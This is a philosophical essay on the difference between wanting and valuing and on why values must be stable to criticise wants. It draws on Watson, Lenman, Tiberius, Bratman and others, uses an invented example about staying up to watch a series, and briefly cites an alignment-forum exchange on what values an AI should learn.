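# Why values must be stable under reflection to criticise wants, and what follows for learning values from behaviour

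## Wanting something and valuing it

Valuing something means thinking it worth pursuing, whereas wanting it means only being inclined to pursue it. The two usually coincide, but they differ often enough that people criticise their own wants by appeal to what they value. Mara, an invented example, wants to be asleep by midnight so that she is rested for work, but on 21 of 30 evenings she stays up to watch another episode of a television series. What does she value, and how could anyone tell?

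A friend who knew only the tally would probably say Mara cares more about the series, while Mara would probably say she cares more about being rested. Neither answer is obviously right. Mara may be describing the person she would like to seem, or repeating what her parents taught her about bedtimes. The friend may be counting evenings when Mara did something she herself thought foolish.

A *want* (or *desire*) is any state that inclines a person to act, whether or not the person thinks its object worthwhile. Hunger is a want, and so is the determination to finish a degree. Some philosophers use "desire" more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that judging a thing good can move a person to act independently of any prior desire. On the wide definition, that judgement is itself a want once it inclines someone to act, so the dispute does not affect Mara's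 case. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes wanting a thing in the merely behavioural sense of being disposed to try to get it from wanting it in some more robust sense. This is not the distinction between wanting and valuing, since a person can be strongly drawn to a thing and still think it a waste of an evening.

A *value* here is an end or principle that a person treats as worth pursuing and uses to judge wants and actions. Mara can value sleep whether or not it is good for her, since people can value things that do them no good.

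The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats *preferences* as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y", and notes that people also use the word for favouring something and for a ranking of choices. A *choice* is the act of taking one of the available options. Because people use "prefer" loosely, "Mara prefers the episode to sleep" is true if it describes what she picks on most evenings, but may well be false if it describes how she rates the two.

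*Reflection* means thinking over one's wants, values and reasons with knowledge of the facts and without the pressure of the moment. Mara might do this on a Sunday afternoon with the television off.

### Watson's two systems

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson separated wanting from valuing to solve a puzzle about freedom. On a familiar view, people are free to the extent that they can get what they want. But then a kleptomaniac who steals looks perfectly free, because he wanted to steal and did. Watson points out that "what one most wants" can mean either the object of the strongest desire, which is the desire the person ends up acting on, or whatever the person ranks highest in worth. The kleptomaniac gets what he most wants in the first sense but not in the second.

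Behind this lies an old disagreement about what reason does, which Watson sets out with some elementary decision theory. Give every possible outcome *o* a number v(o) for how desirable it is. The expected desirability of an action *a* is then

D(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o),

the sum of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of the outcome if the person does *a*. A rational agent takes the action with the highest total. On the picture that Watson associates with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, reason estimates the probabilities and does the sum, and has no view about the numbers v(o). On Plato's picture reason also settles the numbers, because it judges what is worth having and how much.

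The difference affects how Mara can be criticised. If the numbers merely record how strongly she desires each outcome, she can only have got the facts or the arithmetic wrong on those 21 evenings, for instance by underestimating how tired she would be. If the numbers are her judgements of worth, she can also go wrong by watching the episode when she ranks a night's sleep above it and has made no mistake about the facts.

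Watson distinguishes a person's *valuational system* from her *motivational system*. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her to act. The two largely overlap, since valuing something includes wanting it in the appropriate circumstances. But they can diverge, and Watson thinks this makes unfree action possible. He grants that divergence alone does not distinguish ordinary weakness of will from compulsion. So the divergence between Mara's two systems at midnight does not settle whether she could have switched the television off.

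### No value at all, or the wrong strength

A person may want something without valuing it at all. In Watson's example, a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He assigns no value to injuring his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

Watson thinks that people can have persistent desires, and not only sudden impulses, for things they don't value. He imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The man's desire is persistent and has an ordinary explanation, yet he does not think it gives him any reason to act. Watson contrasts him with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will make for the most fulfilling life. The celibate considered the value of sex when he made up his mind, but found more to be said for abstinence. He regards giving up sex as a loss,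 though perhaps a negligible one next to the gains, while the first man thinks he loses nothing by it.

Suppose both men abstain for the rest of their lives. An observer with a complete record of what they did would see no difference between them, though only one of them values what he gives up.

Watson admits that, apart from passing impulses, pure cases of this kind may be rare. Even the estranged man would apparently have to concede that indulgence would be pleasant, which seems to count in its favour. Watson is not sure about this, since an anxious person may get no pleasure from indulgence, and pleasure in a worthless thing may not be good. Even if the man is right to concede this, the distinction still holds, because wanting and valuing can also differ in degree. A person may value what she desires and still desire it more strongly than its place in her ranking warrants.

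Mara's case is most naturally read as this milder kind. She presumably thinks a good episode is worth something, and on a free Saturday she might watch three without regret. The problem at midnight is that her desire to watch the episode is out of proportion to the value she sees in it.

Watson argues that wants differ from values in where they come from and what role they play among the person's other ends, so one cannot tell them apart just by looking at what the person wants. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. Mara's wish to be asleep by midnight could likewise come from tiredness, or from her judgement that it is worth being rested for work.

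It could also come from her upbringing, which is a reason not to side with Mara too quickly. Watson describes someone raised to think divorce should always be avoided, who still feels the aversion despite no longer seeing any justification for staying married. This person may call divorce wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it, but on Watson's view the aversion is still a mere want, as independent of the person's present judgement as hunger is. If Mara's midnight rule is a leftover of this kind, her guilt over the 21 evenings does not show that she values going to bed on time.

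### What a person would say in a cool moment

Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would articulate, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Neither strength of feeling nor moral-sounding language identifies them. The moment has to be cool partly because a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement. Watson concedes that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good, but he thinks that everyone has more or less long-term aims, and norms they are willing to defend, and that these are enough.

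For Watson, to value something is partly to want it, and to want something is to be disposed to try to get it. Values and mere wants therefore both appear in behaviour as dispositions to pursue something, and he expects that it "will not be easy to draw this distinction in behavioral terms". The difference has to lie in the person's attitude to the things she is disposed to pursue.

Watson would count a person's claim to value something as disconfirmed if she were never inclined, in appropriate circumstances, to act on that value. Mara passes this test, assuming that on at least some of the other nine evenings she went to bed because she wanted to be rested. But passing proves little, because a person may regularly act on a want that she does not value at all.

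### The itchy nose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a much smaller example in the comments on John Wentworth's post *What is the alignment problem*. Wentworth had proposed that a person's values are, roughly, whatever the brain takes to be the source of its reward signals. Byrnes objected that this captures what people desire, and that they would not call all of it their values. He gave the example of someone with an itchy nose, who desires to scratch it right now but doesn't really value scratching it.

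Wentworth replied that scratching an itchy nose is a value, though a very minor one, because satisfying desires is worth something when all else is equal. He thought an AI that acted on human values ought to see that the itch gets scratched. Byrnes answered that he would be just as happy if the AI stopped his nose from itching in the first place. He would not say the same about wanting children, because an AI that removed that wish would have taken something from him.

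This test is useful, and Watson had already given a reason for it. He says that any frustrated desire can cause distress and so give a person a reason to get rid of the desire, which she can do by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillisers or cold showers. So Wentworth is right that the itch involves something of value, but the value is in the relief, and scratching is one way to get that relief.

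Some bodily appetites pass the test. Watson points out that people would feel the loss if someone abolished their hunger and fed them on tasteless capsules, because they value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. People don't value having an itch in this way. Mara might gladly take a pill that removed the pull of the next episode at a quarter to twelve, but refuse one that stopped her from ever enjoying the series. The test depends on what she would say about imaginary pills, though, so it has the same weakness as Watson's cool moment. Someone has to ask her, and she has to know her own mind and answer honestly.

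Byrnes (2024) suggests in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* that the thought of a thing can be motivating while the thought of oneself doing it is demotivating, or the reverse. Someone who should be getting up may find the softness of the pillow appealing but not the thought of herself still lying there. Byrnes reserves "value" for cases where both thoughts appeal. This is close to Harry Frankfurt's view that a person's desires about her own desires are what count, a view Watson criticised in *Free Agency*.

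Byrnes's account also hints at a difference in behaviour between wanting something and valuing it. He argues that elaborate planning involves a lot of thinking about oneself. A smoker trying to quit might start planning a drive to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke will break her resolve, but the plan loses its appeal once she notices what she is doing. Reaching for a nearby cigarette takes no such thought. If that is right, a timer that Mara programmed on Sunday to cut off the television would be better evidence of what she values than another evening in the tally. Byrnes supports the idea with everyday cases and a theory of how motivation works in the brain, but he reports no experiment that tests it.

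One commenter in the thread thought the person in bed had two conflicting values, not a want opposed to a value. The commenter argued that if the pillow were a wooden log, the sleeper would happily picture herself doing something about it, so she does value comfort. Byrnes replied that people treat "I don't always act in accordance with my values" as a real admission, and it would be a contradiction if every motive were a value. The commenter took the same sentence to mean that people don't always endorse how their value conflicts turn out, and added that most people are poor at introspection and like to give respectable answers. Watson's distinction can accommodate much of this, because comfort may well be a value, as the episode may be for Mara, and still move a person more than she thinks it should. The remark about introspection is harder to accommodate, because it applies to any method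 that relies on asking people what they value.

Wentworth suggested a simpler distinction, that desires tend to be short-sighted and values longer-term or deeper. This is plausible as a tendency but fails as a criterion, because neither how long a want lasts nor how far in the future its object lies settles whether the person values that object. Watson's estranged man has a lasting desire for something he does not value at all, and Byrnes notes that a person can desire for years to be a father someday.

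Mara criticises her urge to watch the next episode by appealing to her wish to be rested, but that wish also inclines her to act. What must be true of that wish for it to be a standard for judging the urge, rather than just a competing want? And if it does meet that standard's requirements, could anyone find this out by watching what she does?

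## The argument that a standard for criticising wants must be stable

Suppose Mara's wish to be rested vanished every night at a quarter to twelve, just as the pull of the next episode set in, and came back when the credits rolled. She would have plenty to say against the episode at breakfast, and nothing at the one time when it could make a difference. A wish like that could hardly be her standard for judging the urge. Several philosophers hold that people need some steadiness in what they value if they are to judge themselves at all. An argument that draws on their work runs like this:

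1. To criticise a want is to judge it by a standard that could count against it.
2. A standard that changes whenever the want changes can never count against it.
3. So the standard must hold steady while the want rises and falls.
4. When people criticise their own wants, the standard is their values.
5. So values need some stability.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. A standard that no want could fail would be useless for criticising wants, just as a bathroom scale that always showed the weight its owner hoped for would be useless for weighing.

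### Judgements that follow the want

Premise 2 describes something that happens to people when, as Watson puts it, a desire colours their judgement. While a person has such a desire, she is inclined to call its object good, but before and afterwards she thinks otherwise. In a cool moment she will probably regret having been swayed and think she should guard against such desires. Sometimes the conditions in which the desire arises, such as being drunk or drugged, colour her judgement. Watson notes that this makes it harder to identify a person's values. If someone asked Mara at ten to twelve, she might sincerely say that the episode was worth it.

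The table below compares two judgements that Mara might make at a quarter to twelve on five evenings, with the pull of the episode rated on an invented scale from 0 to 10. In the first, she thinks the episode worth staying up for whenever its pull is above 5. In the second, she thinks so only if she has no work the next morning, whatever the pull.

| Evening | Pull of the episode | Work next morning | Judgement that tracks the pull | Judgement that ignores the pull |
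|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | Yes | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Tuesday | 3 | Yes | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| Wednesday | 9 | Yes | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Thursday | 2 | Yes | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| Saturday | 7 | No | Worth it | Worth it |

Mara strongly wants to watch an episode on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday. The judgement that depends on how strongly she wants to watch is favourable on all three evenings, and unfavourable only on Tuesday and Thursday, when there is hardly any want to criticise. The judgement that doesn't depend on this is against the episode on Monday and Wednesday and for it on Saturday. This second standard is stable because the strength of her want doesn't affect it, even though its answer changes from night to night.

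A standard can refer to the want and still be steady in this way. Watson distinguishes cases where a want colours someone's judgement from a harmless case, in which someone thinks it worthwhile to eat when she is hungry. She may think this even when she has no appetite. Her hunger affects whether she should eat now, but not her view of when eating is worthwhile.

As worded, premise 2 is a little too strong. An ascetic who distrusts pleasure might think worse of a thing the more she craves it. Her verdict would change whenever the craving changed, but it would always count against the craving. A standard becomes useless for criticising a want only if it changes to agree with that want, and premise 2 should be read that way. The ascetic is not much of an exception anyway, because her principle that a strong craving is a bad sign stays the same.

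### Whether the standard is always a value

Premise 4 is true of only some criticism. *The Primacy of the Passions* (Lenman 2018) describes a man who sees a television programme about skiing, books a holiday, and hates it because it is cold and frightening and the food is awful. A friend who knew him well could have criticised his want beforehand by telling him that he wouldn't enjoy himself. This criticism corrects a belief, which Hume's picture of reason allows. But it still relies on a stable want. The warning counts against the trip only because the man wants to enjoy his holidays and will still want to when he is on the slopes.

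Premise 4 is more plausible when the person has the facts right and still thinks the want is not worth acting on. At midnight Mara knows how tired she will be, so if she criticises her urge, she must be relying on a view about what is worth having.

The argument risks becoming trivial here. Tiberius (2000) argues in *Humean heroism* that desires and other favourable attitudes can constitute a person's values, and can justify what she does, if they are organised in the right way. Lenman (2018) explains in *The That* that, on Tiberius's view, the attitudes that matter are *value commitments*. A person stably identifies with them, they hold up when she examines them critically, and they are important enough to shape how she plans and assesses her life. Merely choosing something is not enough, because her attitudes and choices must form a pattern that amounts to her taking herself to have reasons.

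If every value were a value commitment in Tiberius's sense, the conclusion that values need stability would be true by definition. All the difficulty would then lie in premise 4, because one would have to show that people criticise their wants by durable commitments and not by whatever they happen to think worthwhile at the time. It is better to define value without mentioning how long a value lasts, so that the need for stability has to be established by the argument.

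The argument requires only some of a person's values to be stable at any one time. Watson observes that a person can disown some ends only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, so she cannot coherently disown her whole system of values. James Lenman (2009) makes the same point in *The Politics of the Self*, using the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. If Mara came to think her midnight rule fussy, she would be judging it by something else she valued, perhaps being easy-going, and she would have to keep valuing that while she criticised the rule.

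### A verdict that lasts one minute

The argument is weakest at the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Premise 2 rules out a standard that shifts to agree with the want, but a standard can be independent of the want and still be very short-lived. Suppose that at 11:52 Mara thinks, for one minute, that the series is drivel and that staying up for it is idiotic. Throughout that minute she still badly wants to watch, so the want is not producing the thought, and the thought counts against the want. She has therefore criticised her want in the sense of premise 1, by a standard that lasted only a minute. So far the argument has shown only that the standard must not depend on the want. It needs further support to show that the standard must also be stable over time.

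One might reply that such a brief verdict has no better claim on Mara than the want it condemns, since both arose without her choosing and both will be gone by morning. Lenman thinks a desire has much claim on a person's attention only if it is fairly strong, reasonably durable and fits with her values and ideals, and it would be odd to ask less of a verdict.

I don't think this reply rescues premise 3 by itself, because a judgement of worth differs in kind from a want, however long either lasts. If Watson's squash player has an urge to hit his opponent for ten seconds, and thinks it a vile idea for the same ten seconds, his judgement still counts as a criticism of the urge.

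The reply does better when one verdict conflicts with another. Suppose Mara thinks the episode worth it at 11:50, drivel at 11:52, and worth it again at 11:54. All three are judgements of worth, so she cannot choose between them by kind. *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, a discussion of the philosopher David Velleman's views, holds that a person can similarly find a joke funny for a moment although it isn't funny even by her own standards. Her sense of humour is a more stable subset of her tendencies to be amused, and it leaves out amusement that comes from obscuring factors. In the same way, Mara could discount the verdict that doesn't fit what she usually thinks.

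But the example also suggests that a reaction's brevity may be only a symptom of what discredits it. The odd burst of laughter came from something obscuring the person's view, and reactions with that sort of cause tend not to last. Mara's minute of contempt for the series could have come from a headache, or it could have been the one minute in the week when she saw the series clearly. Steadiness is therefore some evidence that a verdict is really hers and not a by-product of her mood, but it is far from proof, and a short-lived verdict can be right.

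### Plans and regrets

Stability matters much more once Mara has to act on her verdict. On Sunday she sets a timer to cut off the television at a quarter to twelve on Wednesday. If by then she no longer cares about being rested, the timer is just a nuisance, as if someone else had set it. Lenman illustrates this problem with an example from the writer G. K. Chesterton, in which a man wants a blue world and starts painting things blue. He would make slow progress if he painted one blade of grass a day, but none if he changed his favourite colour every day.

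On any given day Chesterton's man has a good standard, by which he can fault a red fence for not being blue. But his standard doesn't last as long as the job. Premise 3 leaves open how long a standard must last, and this example suggests that it must last about as long as the plans that depend on it. Mara's concern for being rested must last a few hours if she is to get an early night, and a month if she is to sleep regularly for a month.

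The possibility of regret is a different reason for wanting a stable standard. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in a 1946 book that Lenman quotes, described consistency partly as the "non-acceptance now of what we shall later be unwilling to adhere to". Lewis thought that if people could never come to regret what they now value and do, consistency would have no point and acting rationally would be no different from acting perversely.

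That last claim looks too strong. A creature incapable of regret could still make mistakes, such as taking a wrong turn on its way to food. Regret also doesn't strictly require a standard the person has always held, since a convert may regret years she spent contentedly living by standards she has since given up. But a stable standard matters for *expecting* regret. The thought of breakfast can restrain Mara at midnight if she knows she will mind being tired then, just as she minds the prospect now, but not if she has no idea what she will care about in the morning.

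A person can criticise a want by any standard that does not simply follow that want, so the one-minute verdict is a counterexample to premise 3 as a claim about all criticism. But she cannot make plans by a standard that will be gone before she carries them out, or hold back now for fear of judging herself by it later. Criticism that can guide plans and restraint in these ways is more useful, and most of the criticism people care about is of this kind. To conclude that values must persist, the argument needs the extra premise that people use their values to guide conduct over time.

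### Steady likings as a source of reasons

Lenman also argues for stability from how we make sense of our own choices, rather than from criticism. Suppose someone with a more or less stable disposition to like blue things picks a blue cup. When she tries to make sense of her choice, she can say that she chose the cup because it was blue. Lenman thinks that if her likings were a "fluctuating chaos", she could say only that she wanted to. Her steady liking makes the colour a reason, at least for her, even before any reflection.

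The reason she gives is also about the cup, not her state of mind. Lenman, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, calls the features people cite in such reasons desirability characteristics. They let people speak of their reasons as lying in the things they choose, which gives talk of reasons a certain objectivity it could not otherwise have.

If this is right, stability matters much earlier than the five-step argument suggests, because a person would need some of it to have anything to weigh, let alone a standard to weigh it by. But it is unclear how much of this depends on stability over time. A woman who liked blue things for only one minute would, during that minute, take the blue cup, plate and spoon and leave the red ones. It seems natural to say that she takes each of them because it is blue. Her liking covers a range of objects, which already distinguishes it from a bare impulse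 towards one particular cup.

Lenman could answer that the explanation would be useless a minute later, to her or anyone else. Another of his examples supports this. Over lunch in Sheffield, a man called Ernest says that he likes Jane and would rather eat with her than with Samantha, that he ordered salad for his health, and that it would be silly to spend the time and money on lunch in New York. A few hours later he is in New York eating steak with Samantha, and sees nothing odd about it. Anyone who had heard him at lunch would start to lose their sense of who he is, especially if he did this often.

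Ernest's reasons at lunchtime made sense at the time, but his later behaviour makes it hard to use them to understand him or predict what he will do next. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn what Ernest values, but it doesn't show that a brief liking can never supply a reason.

A desire can be stable without being a value. Watson's estranged man has a persistent desire and could probably say what attracts him, but he gives the attraction no weight. Lenman accepts that stability alone does not make a desire a commitment, and thinks the person must also stably endorse it on reflection.

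### Failing by every standard

Tiberius had earlier connected stability with judging one's life as a whole. The idea of surveying one's life in this way comes from Hume, and Lenman calls the test "Hume's standard", which a life meets if the person living it can look it over and stably approve. In a passage Lenman quotes from *Full Information and Ideal Deliberation* (1997), Tiberius argues that a survey needs standards of evaluation, and that these must be stable commitments, values or ideals that the person believes should guide her choices. Without them, Tiberius concludes, "we could have no self-survey at all".

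Lenman agrees that unstable commitments make Hume's standard hard to meet, but denies that they always make it impossible to apply. He imagines being a bit like Chesterton's man and waking up each morning with a completely new set of long-term plans and ideals. Over a lifetime, this would give him thousands of perspectives from which to judge his life. Yet he could easily judge it, because it would fail by all of them. For example, he would hardly have practised when he came to care about music, and would own no land when he came to care about farming.

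The reverse can happen too. Lenman describes Fred, a right-wing Christian conservative, and Frank, a secular liberal. They disagree about whether a pioneering trade unionist lived well, but both might admire the life of a dedicated doctor. A dedicated doctor whose outlook changed from roughly Fred's to roughly Frank's halfway through her life could therefore still meet Hume's standard.

In these examples, there is a straightforward verdict on a person's life only if their successive standards agree about it. The life fails if it meets none of the standards and passes if it meets all of them. Stable values ensure agreement because the standard never changes, but standards that change can also agree about a particular life.

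Lenman's claim that the changeable man fails by every standard depends on what the standards are. Long-term plans and ideals take sustained effort, so a man who gives each of them a single day will do badly by nearly all of them. But if he wakes up one morning valuing variety above everything else, his life has been a great success by that day's standard. Lenman's conclusion therefore holds for the case he describes only if none of the man's ideals is of this kind.

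Even with that restriction, the example counts against Tiberius's stronger claim. It also supports the objection to premise 3, because someone can condemn an entire life from an outlook that lasts one day. This is compatible with Watson's suspicion that when a split in someone's outlook is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. Watson is discussing tensions and conflicts within a person's standpoint, and Chesterton's man has only one favourite colour at a time. Each day he can survey his life and be dismayed by it, but he can't do anything about it that he will still think worth doing the next day.

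### A demand of reason or a human concern

Tiberius argues that everyone must care about stability, whatever kind of creature they happen to be. On her view, a *stability standard* is one of the norms that make practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, the activity it is. Someone who sees no relevance at all in violations of this norm does not count as reasoning, even badly. She adds that people can use the standard to deliberate about their ends as well as the means to them, although reason alone does not prescribe any particular end.

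Tiberius (2002) also makes a more modest claim in *Virtue and practical deliberation*, where she treats stability as a virtue because it makes reasoners of a certain sort reason better, given the goal of an important kind of deliberation. Someone who did not share that goal could apparently do without the virtue. The ambitious claim applies to anyone who reasons about what to do, whether or not they share that goal.

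Lenman thinks the need for stability is deep but contingent, and he illustrates this with two kinds of imaginary creature. His Anchorites live alone on a large planet, never meet, and have no wish to, so they have no use for shared norms. The life of a Super-Anchorite divides into brief moments, and at each one it cares only about what it is doing and what is happening to it then, not about its past or future.

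Lenman admits that this is hard to imagine. If his own past selves had never worked for an exam, saved any money or kept a friend, he would be poor and lonely today, and he would mind. So he gives the Super-Anchorites very simple needs. They want to go on eating plankton, which is always plentiful. Such creatures have no use for stability, and they have nothing like the reflection people use to try to achieve it.

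People are different because they care at one time about how things are for them at another. Lenman gives the example of someone who at six o'clock wants to hear a radio programme at half past, and who at a quarter to seven is listening to it and still wants to be. Lenman thinks someone with no concern for a stable outlook would be very odd, but not necessarily irrational. He therefore prefers the word "stability" to Lewis's "consistency", which suggests a rule of logic. Chesterton's man may be quite good at logic, but he is "bad at living". Lewis would have resisted this contrast, because he wanted to derive the norms of logic from the norms of rational action.

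The two positions are closer than they look. Reasoning takes time, and an end has to last at least until the reasoning is over. Suppose Mara starts working out how much sleep she would get if she watched a fifty-minute episode. If she stopped caring about sleep before she finished, the answer would be of no use to her. Even a Super-Anchorite choosing between two clumps of plankton has to keep wanting plankton until it chooses. Reasoning about what to do does seem to require that much stability, as Tiberius claims, but it may amount to a few seconds.

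Reasoning about matters that take months or years, such as a career, requires stability over that time. Lenman can accept this too, and add that a creature that never thinks about such matters is making no mistake. A norm that is part of an activity applies only to those who take part in it, and Tiberius would need a further argument to show that everyone has to take part.

Tiberius's later work may offer one such argument, although it concerns the coherence of a person's values more than their stability. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Reflective Life*, she holds that having any reflective values commits a person to valuing both satisfaction with her life and directing it herself, and that these two values require coherence. If that is right, nobody with reflective values could opt out by saying that she happens not to care. But that is a strong claim,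 and a person devoted to obeying a religious order might well deny that she values directing her own life.

On present evidence Lenman's view seems safer, and the argument about wants still works if that view is right. Mara cares how she will feel tomorrow, so she has a use for a standard that will still hold in the morning. If she sincerely didn't care, a friend's reminder about the alarm clock wouldn't move her. The friend might think she was making a mess of her life, but couldn't show on that ground alone that she had made a mistake in reasoning.

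## What kind of stability, and how much

People who call a value stable may mean that it has lasted for years, that passing moods don't shift it, that its holder doesn't keep reconsidering it, or that she would stand by it if she did. An attitude can have any one of these properties without the other three. The properties can also conflict in practice, because a person who wants her values to last has a reason to keep one that she would drop if she thought about it.

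### Four properties

Take Mara's view that being rested for work matters more than another episode.

- It has *persistence* to the extent that she goes on holding it over time, for a week or for thirty years.
- It has *independence from the moment* if she would hold it whatever her mood, and however strongly she wanted to watch.
- It has *resistance to reconsideration* if she does not reopen the question without some special reason.
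- It has *stability under reflection* if she would still hold it after further reflection.

Resistance to reconsideration affects whether someone starts to reflect, while stability under reflection depends on what she would still hold afterwards. To hold a want in this sense, she must stand by it and not merely go on feeling it. A smoker's craving may last through a whole day of thinking about it, but it is stable under reflection only if he also stands by it.

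A gambler may have thought for twenty years that betting is worth the money, but only because he has craved it all that time. He reopens the question every payday with the racing page in front of him, and an hour's clear thought would change his mind. His opinion is persistent but not stable in any other way. An opinion can also be stable only in being independent of the moment. Mara's one-minute verdict against the series is an example if she took it from a scathing review, is willing to think again, and would then notice that the critic was writing about a different programme.

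An attitude can resist reconsideration without being stable in other ways. A man who has drunk four glasses of wine announces that he will sell his house and plant a vineyard, and he refuses to hear any objection. But the plan came from the wine and would not survive an hour's thought, and he has dropped it by breakfast. An attitude can also be stable under reflection without being stable in other ways. A woman at a funeral thinks that she ought to ring her sister more often. The thought depends on her grief, she questions it on the way home, and she has forgotten it by the weekend, but she would have kept it if she had thought it through.

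Most attitudes have some mixture of the four properties. The table below sets out four hard cases. The first is a smoker's unwelcome craving. The second, from Watson, is an aversion to divorce left over from a strict upbringing. The third, from *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023), is Barak, a depressed man who says he values his partnership but shows almost no sign of it. The fourth is a man who gives up meat overnight, on principle, and never goes back.

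| Case | Persistence | Independence from the moment | Resistance to reconsideration | Stability under reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A craving that lasts for decades | Yes | No, it varies with stress and company | Does not apply, since he never decided to have it | No, he wishes he were rid of it |
| An aversion to divorce kept only from upbringing | Yes | Yes | No, the person has reconsidered and sees no justification | No |
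| Barak's valuing of his partnership | Yes, if valuing can outlast its signs | Yes, on the same condition | Apparently | Hard to tell while he is depressed |
| A sudden conversion that lasts | Yes, though nobody could be sure on the first day | Yes, if it outlives the first excitement | Possibly | Yes, if he thinks it over and keeps it |

The aversion to divorce is a problem for the argument that a standard must be steady. It lasts for years, doesn't change however much the person wants to leave the marriage, and counts against that want. It is as persistent and as independent of momentary wants as any value could be. But the person sees nothing worthwhile in it, so persistence and independence cannot be enough to make something a value.

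A value's persistence should mean that it is going to last, not that it already has a long record. A man who has just given up meat on principle is already judging his appetite for bacon by that principle on his first morning without it. If persistence required a long record, he would not yet value anything new, which seems wrong. He may have good grounds for thinking the principle will last, though his family will probably wait to see whether it does.

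### Barak and Abby

Barak used to work hard at resolving tensions with his partner Abby, share in her good and bad fortune, and take her needs seriously when he made decisions. Then his work went badly, he lost touch with close friends, his health declined and he became seriously depressed. He now does and feels almost none of what he used to for Abby, but if asked, he would still say sincerely that he values the partnership.

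Whether he is right depends on what valuing is. On what Jahn and Beck call the *surface-account*, to value something is just to have enough of the dispositions characteristic of valuing it, such as making sacrifices for a partner, being moved by what happens to her, and giving her needs special weight in deliberation. On the *layer-account*, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. The dispositions are then effects and evidence of the valuing, and a person can lose them but keep the value.

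One could object that depression only masks Barak's dispositions, since he would seem to have had them throughout if they all came back when a drug lifted it. Jahn and Beck answer by distinguishing the disposition to give special weight to a partner's needs from the disposition to do so when not depressed. Barak lacks the first even if he has the second. Jahn and Beck concede that people who accept the surface-account can disagree about which dispositions matter for valuing. If only the second matters, Barak still values the partnership on the surface-account too.

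Given the dispositions Jahn and Beck choose, the surface-account makes values depend heavily on mood. A depression deep enough to stop Barak from acting on his value would also remove the value, so he could not use it to criticise his own withdrawal. Depressed people do criticise themselves in this way, and doing so is often part of what makes depression painful. The layer-account allows for this self-criticism, but it also allows Barak to have a value that represents the partnership as valuable and never counts against anything he does.

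How Barak reacts when he ignores Abby would help show whether he still holds the value. If he thinks he is failing her, he is still judging himself by it, and it has survived the loss of nearly everything else. If he only professes it when someone asks, there is much less reason to believe him. Lenman, following Tiberius, observes that depression, frustration and distraction disturb people's ordinary likings, but that their reflective endorsements can be steadier. Barak may be an example, though his word alone doesn't establish it.

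### Valuing as a policy

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of valuing explains why values should be somewhat steady. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he holds that to value something is, in the basic case, to have a policy, or general intention, of treating it as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that leads one to act. For example, Mara might have a policy of counting a good night's sleep as a strong reason whenever she has work the next day.

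*Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013), which examines Bratman's account, compares such policies to those of a recruitment committee. The committee might decide to give heavy weight to an applicant's field, use affirmative action as a tie-breaker, and ignore rank. On Bratman's view, a person who values something has made a similar decision about what to give weight to in her own deliberations. Valuing something is different from judging it to be good. Mara may think that learning the cello is good and still give it no weight when she plans her week, since nobody can make room for every good she recognises.

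In Bratman's main example, someone enjoys wine with dinner but also wants to work afterwards. As a general pattern, she ranks one glass above two, because the second ruins the evening's work. When the second glass is offered at dinner, she briefly ranks two above one, just this once. Like Mara with her conflicting verdicts at 11:50 and 11:52, she has to decide which of two evaluations to act on.

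Bratman thinks the ranking that favours the second glass is a commitment about how to reason during the meal, whereas the one-glass policy organises Mara's thought and action across many evenings. He connects this with the view, descended from John Locke, that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. Attitudes that help to connect a person's life in this way have a better claim to settle where she stands, so the policy can outrank the evaluation of the moment. If this is right, a verdict's persistence is both evidence that it is really Mara's and part of what makes it hers.

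Millgram objects that Bratman never properly argues for that step. A policy can help hold a person's life together without expressing where that person stands. Millgram describes spending summer afternoons, year after year, working out policies for what he would do if he were suddenly rich, such as endowing a professorship with an embarrassing title. These fantasies run through his life and he has no wish to change them, but they do not express where he stands. The objection seems right as far as it goes. The fact that a policy has lasted may be some reason to give it weight, but a person can keep a policy for years without taking it seriously.

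### Two presumptions

Policies would be useless if people reconsidered them at every opportunity, since nobody has the time or the attention. Bratman therefore argues for a defeasible presumption against *reconsidering* a policy, meaning one that good enough reasons can override. His justification is practical, because people with sensible habits about when not to reopen a question tend to be better at achieving their own ends.

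The diner's case is harder because she has already reopened the question. Bratman proposes a second presumption for her, against *revising* the policy. It puts the burden of proof on the challenge to the policy, but it does not count the policy's existence as a further reason in its favour. The presumption lapses if she distrusts the way she formed the policy. Bratman also thinks her present ranking would normally override it. She adopted the policy because of what she valued, so clinging to it when she now values something else would be "policy worship".

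The diner can rationally stick to her one-glass policy because she knows that she would later regret drinking the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. Planning agents normally identify with their future points of view, so this knowledge discredits her present ranking.

A person may even be rational to follow through on an intention that she would give up if she deliberated again. Hinchman (2017) takes this as the central puzzle about the stability of intention, since we would expect her view as she acts to determine what it is rational for her to do. Part of his answer is that when she commits herself, she expects to be "swept along", when the time comes, by the story through which she understands what she is doing. Whether or not that answer works, the puzzle shows that an intention can resist reconsideration even though she would drop it if she did reconsider.

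The timing of the reconsideration matters, though. If Mara would drop her bedtime policy on reconsidering it at midnight, with the episode loading, that does not make the policy unstable under reflection. Reconsidering it on Sunday afternoon is the better test. Resistance to reconsideration is useful to her mainly because it stops her from dropping policies at midnight that she would endorse on Sunday.

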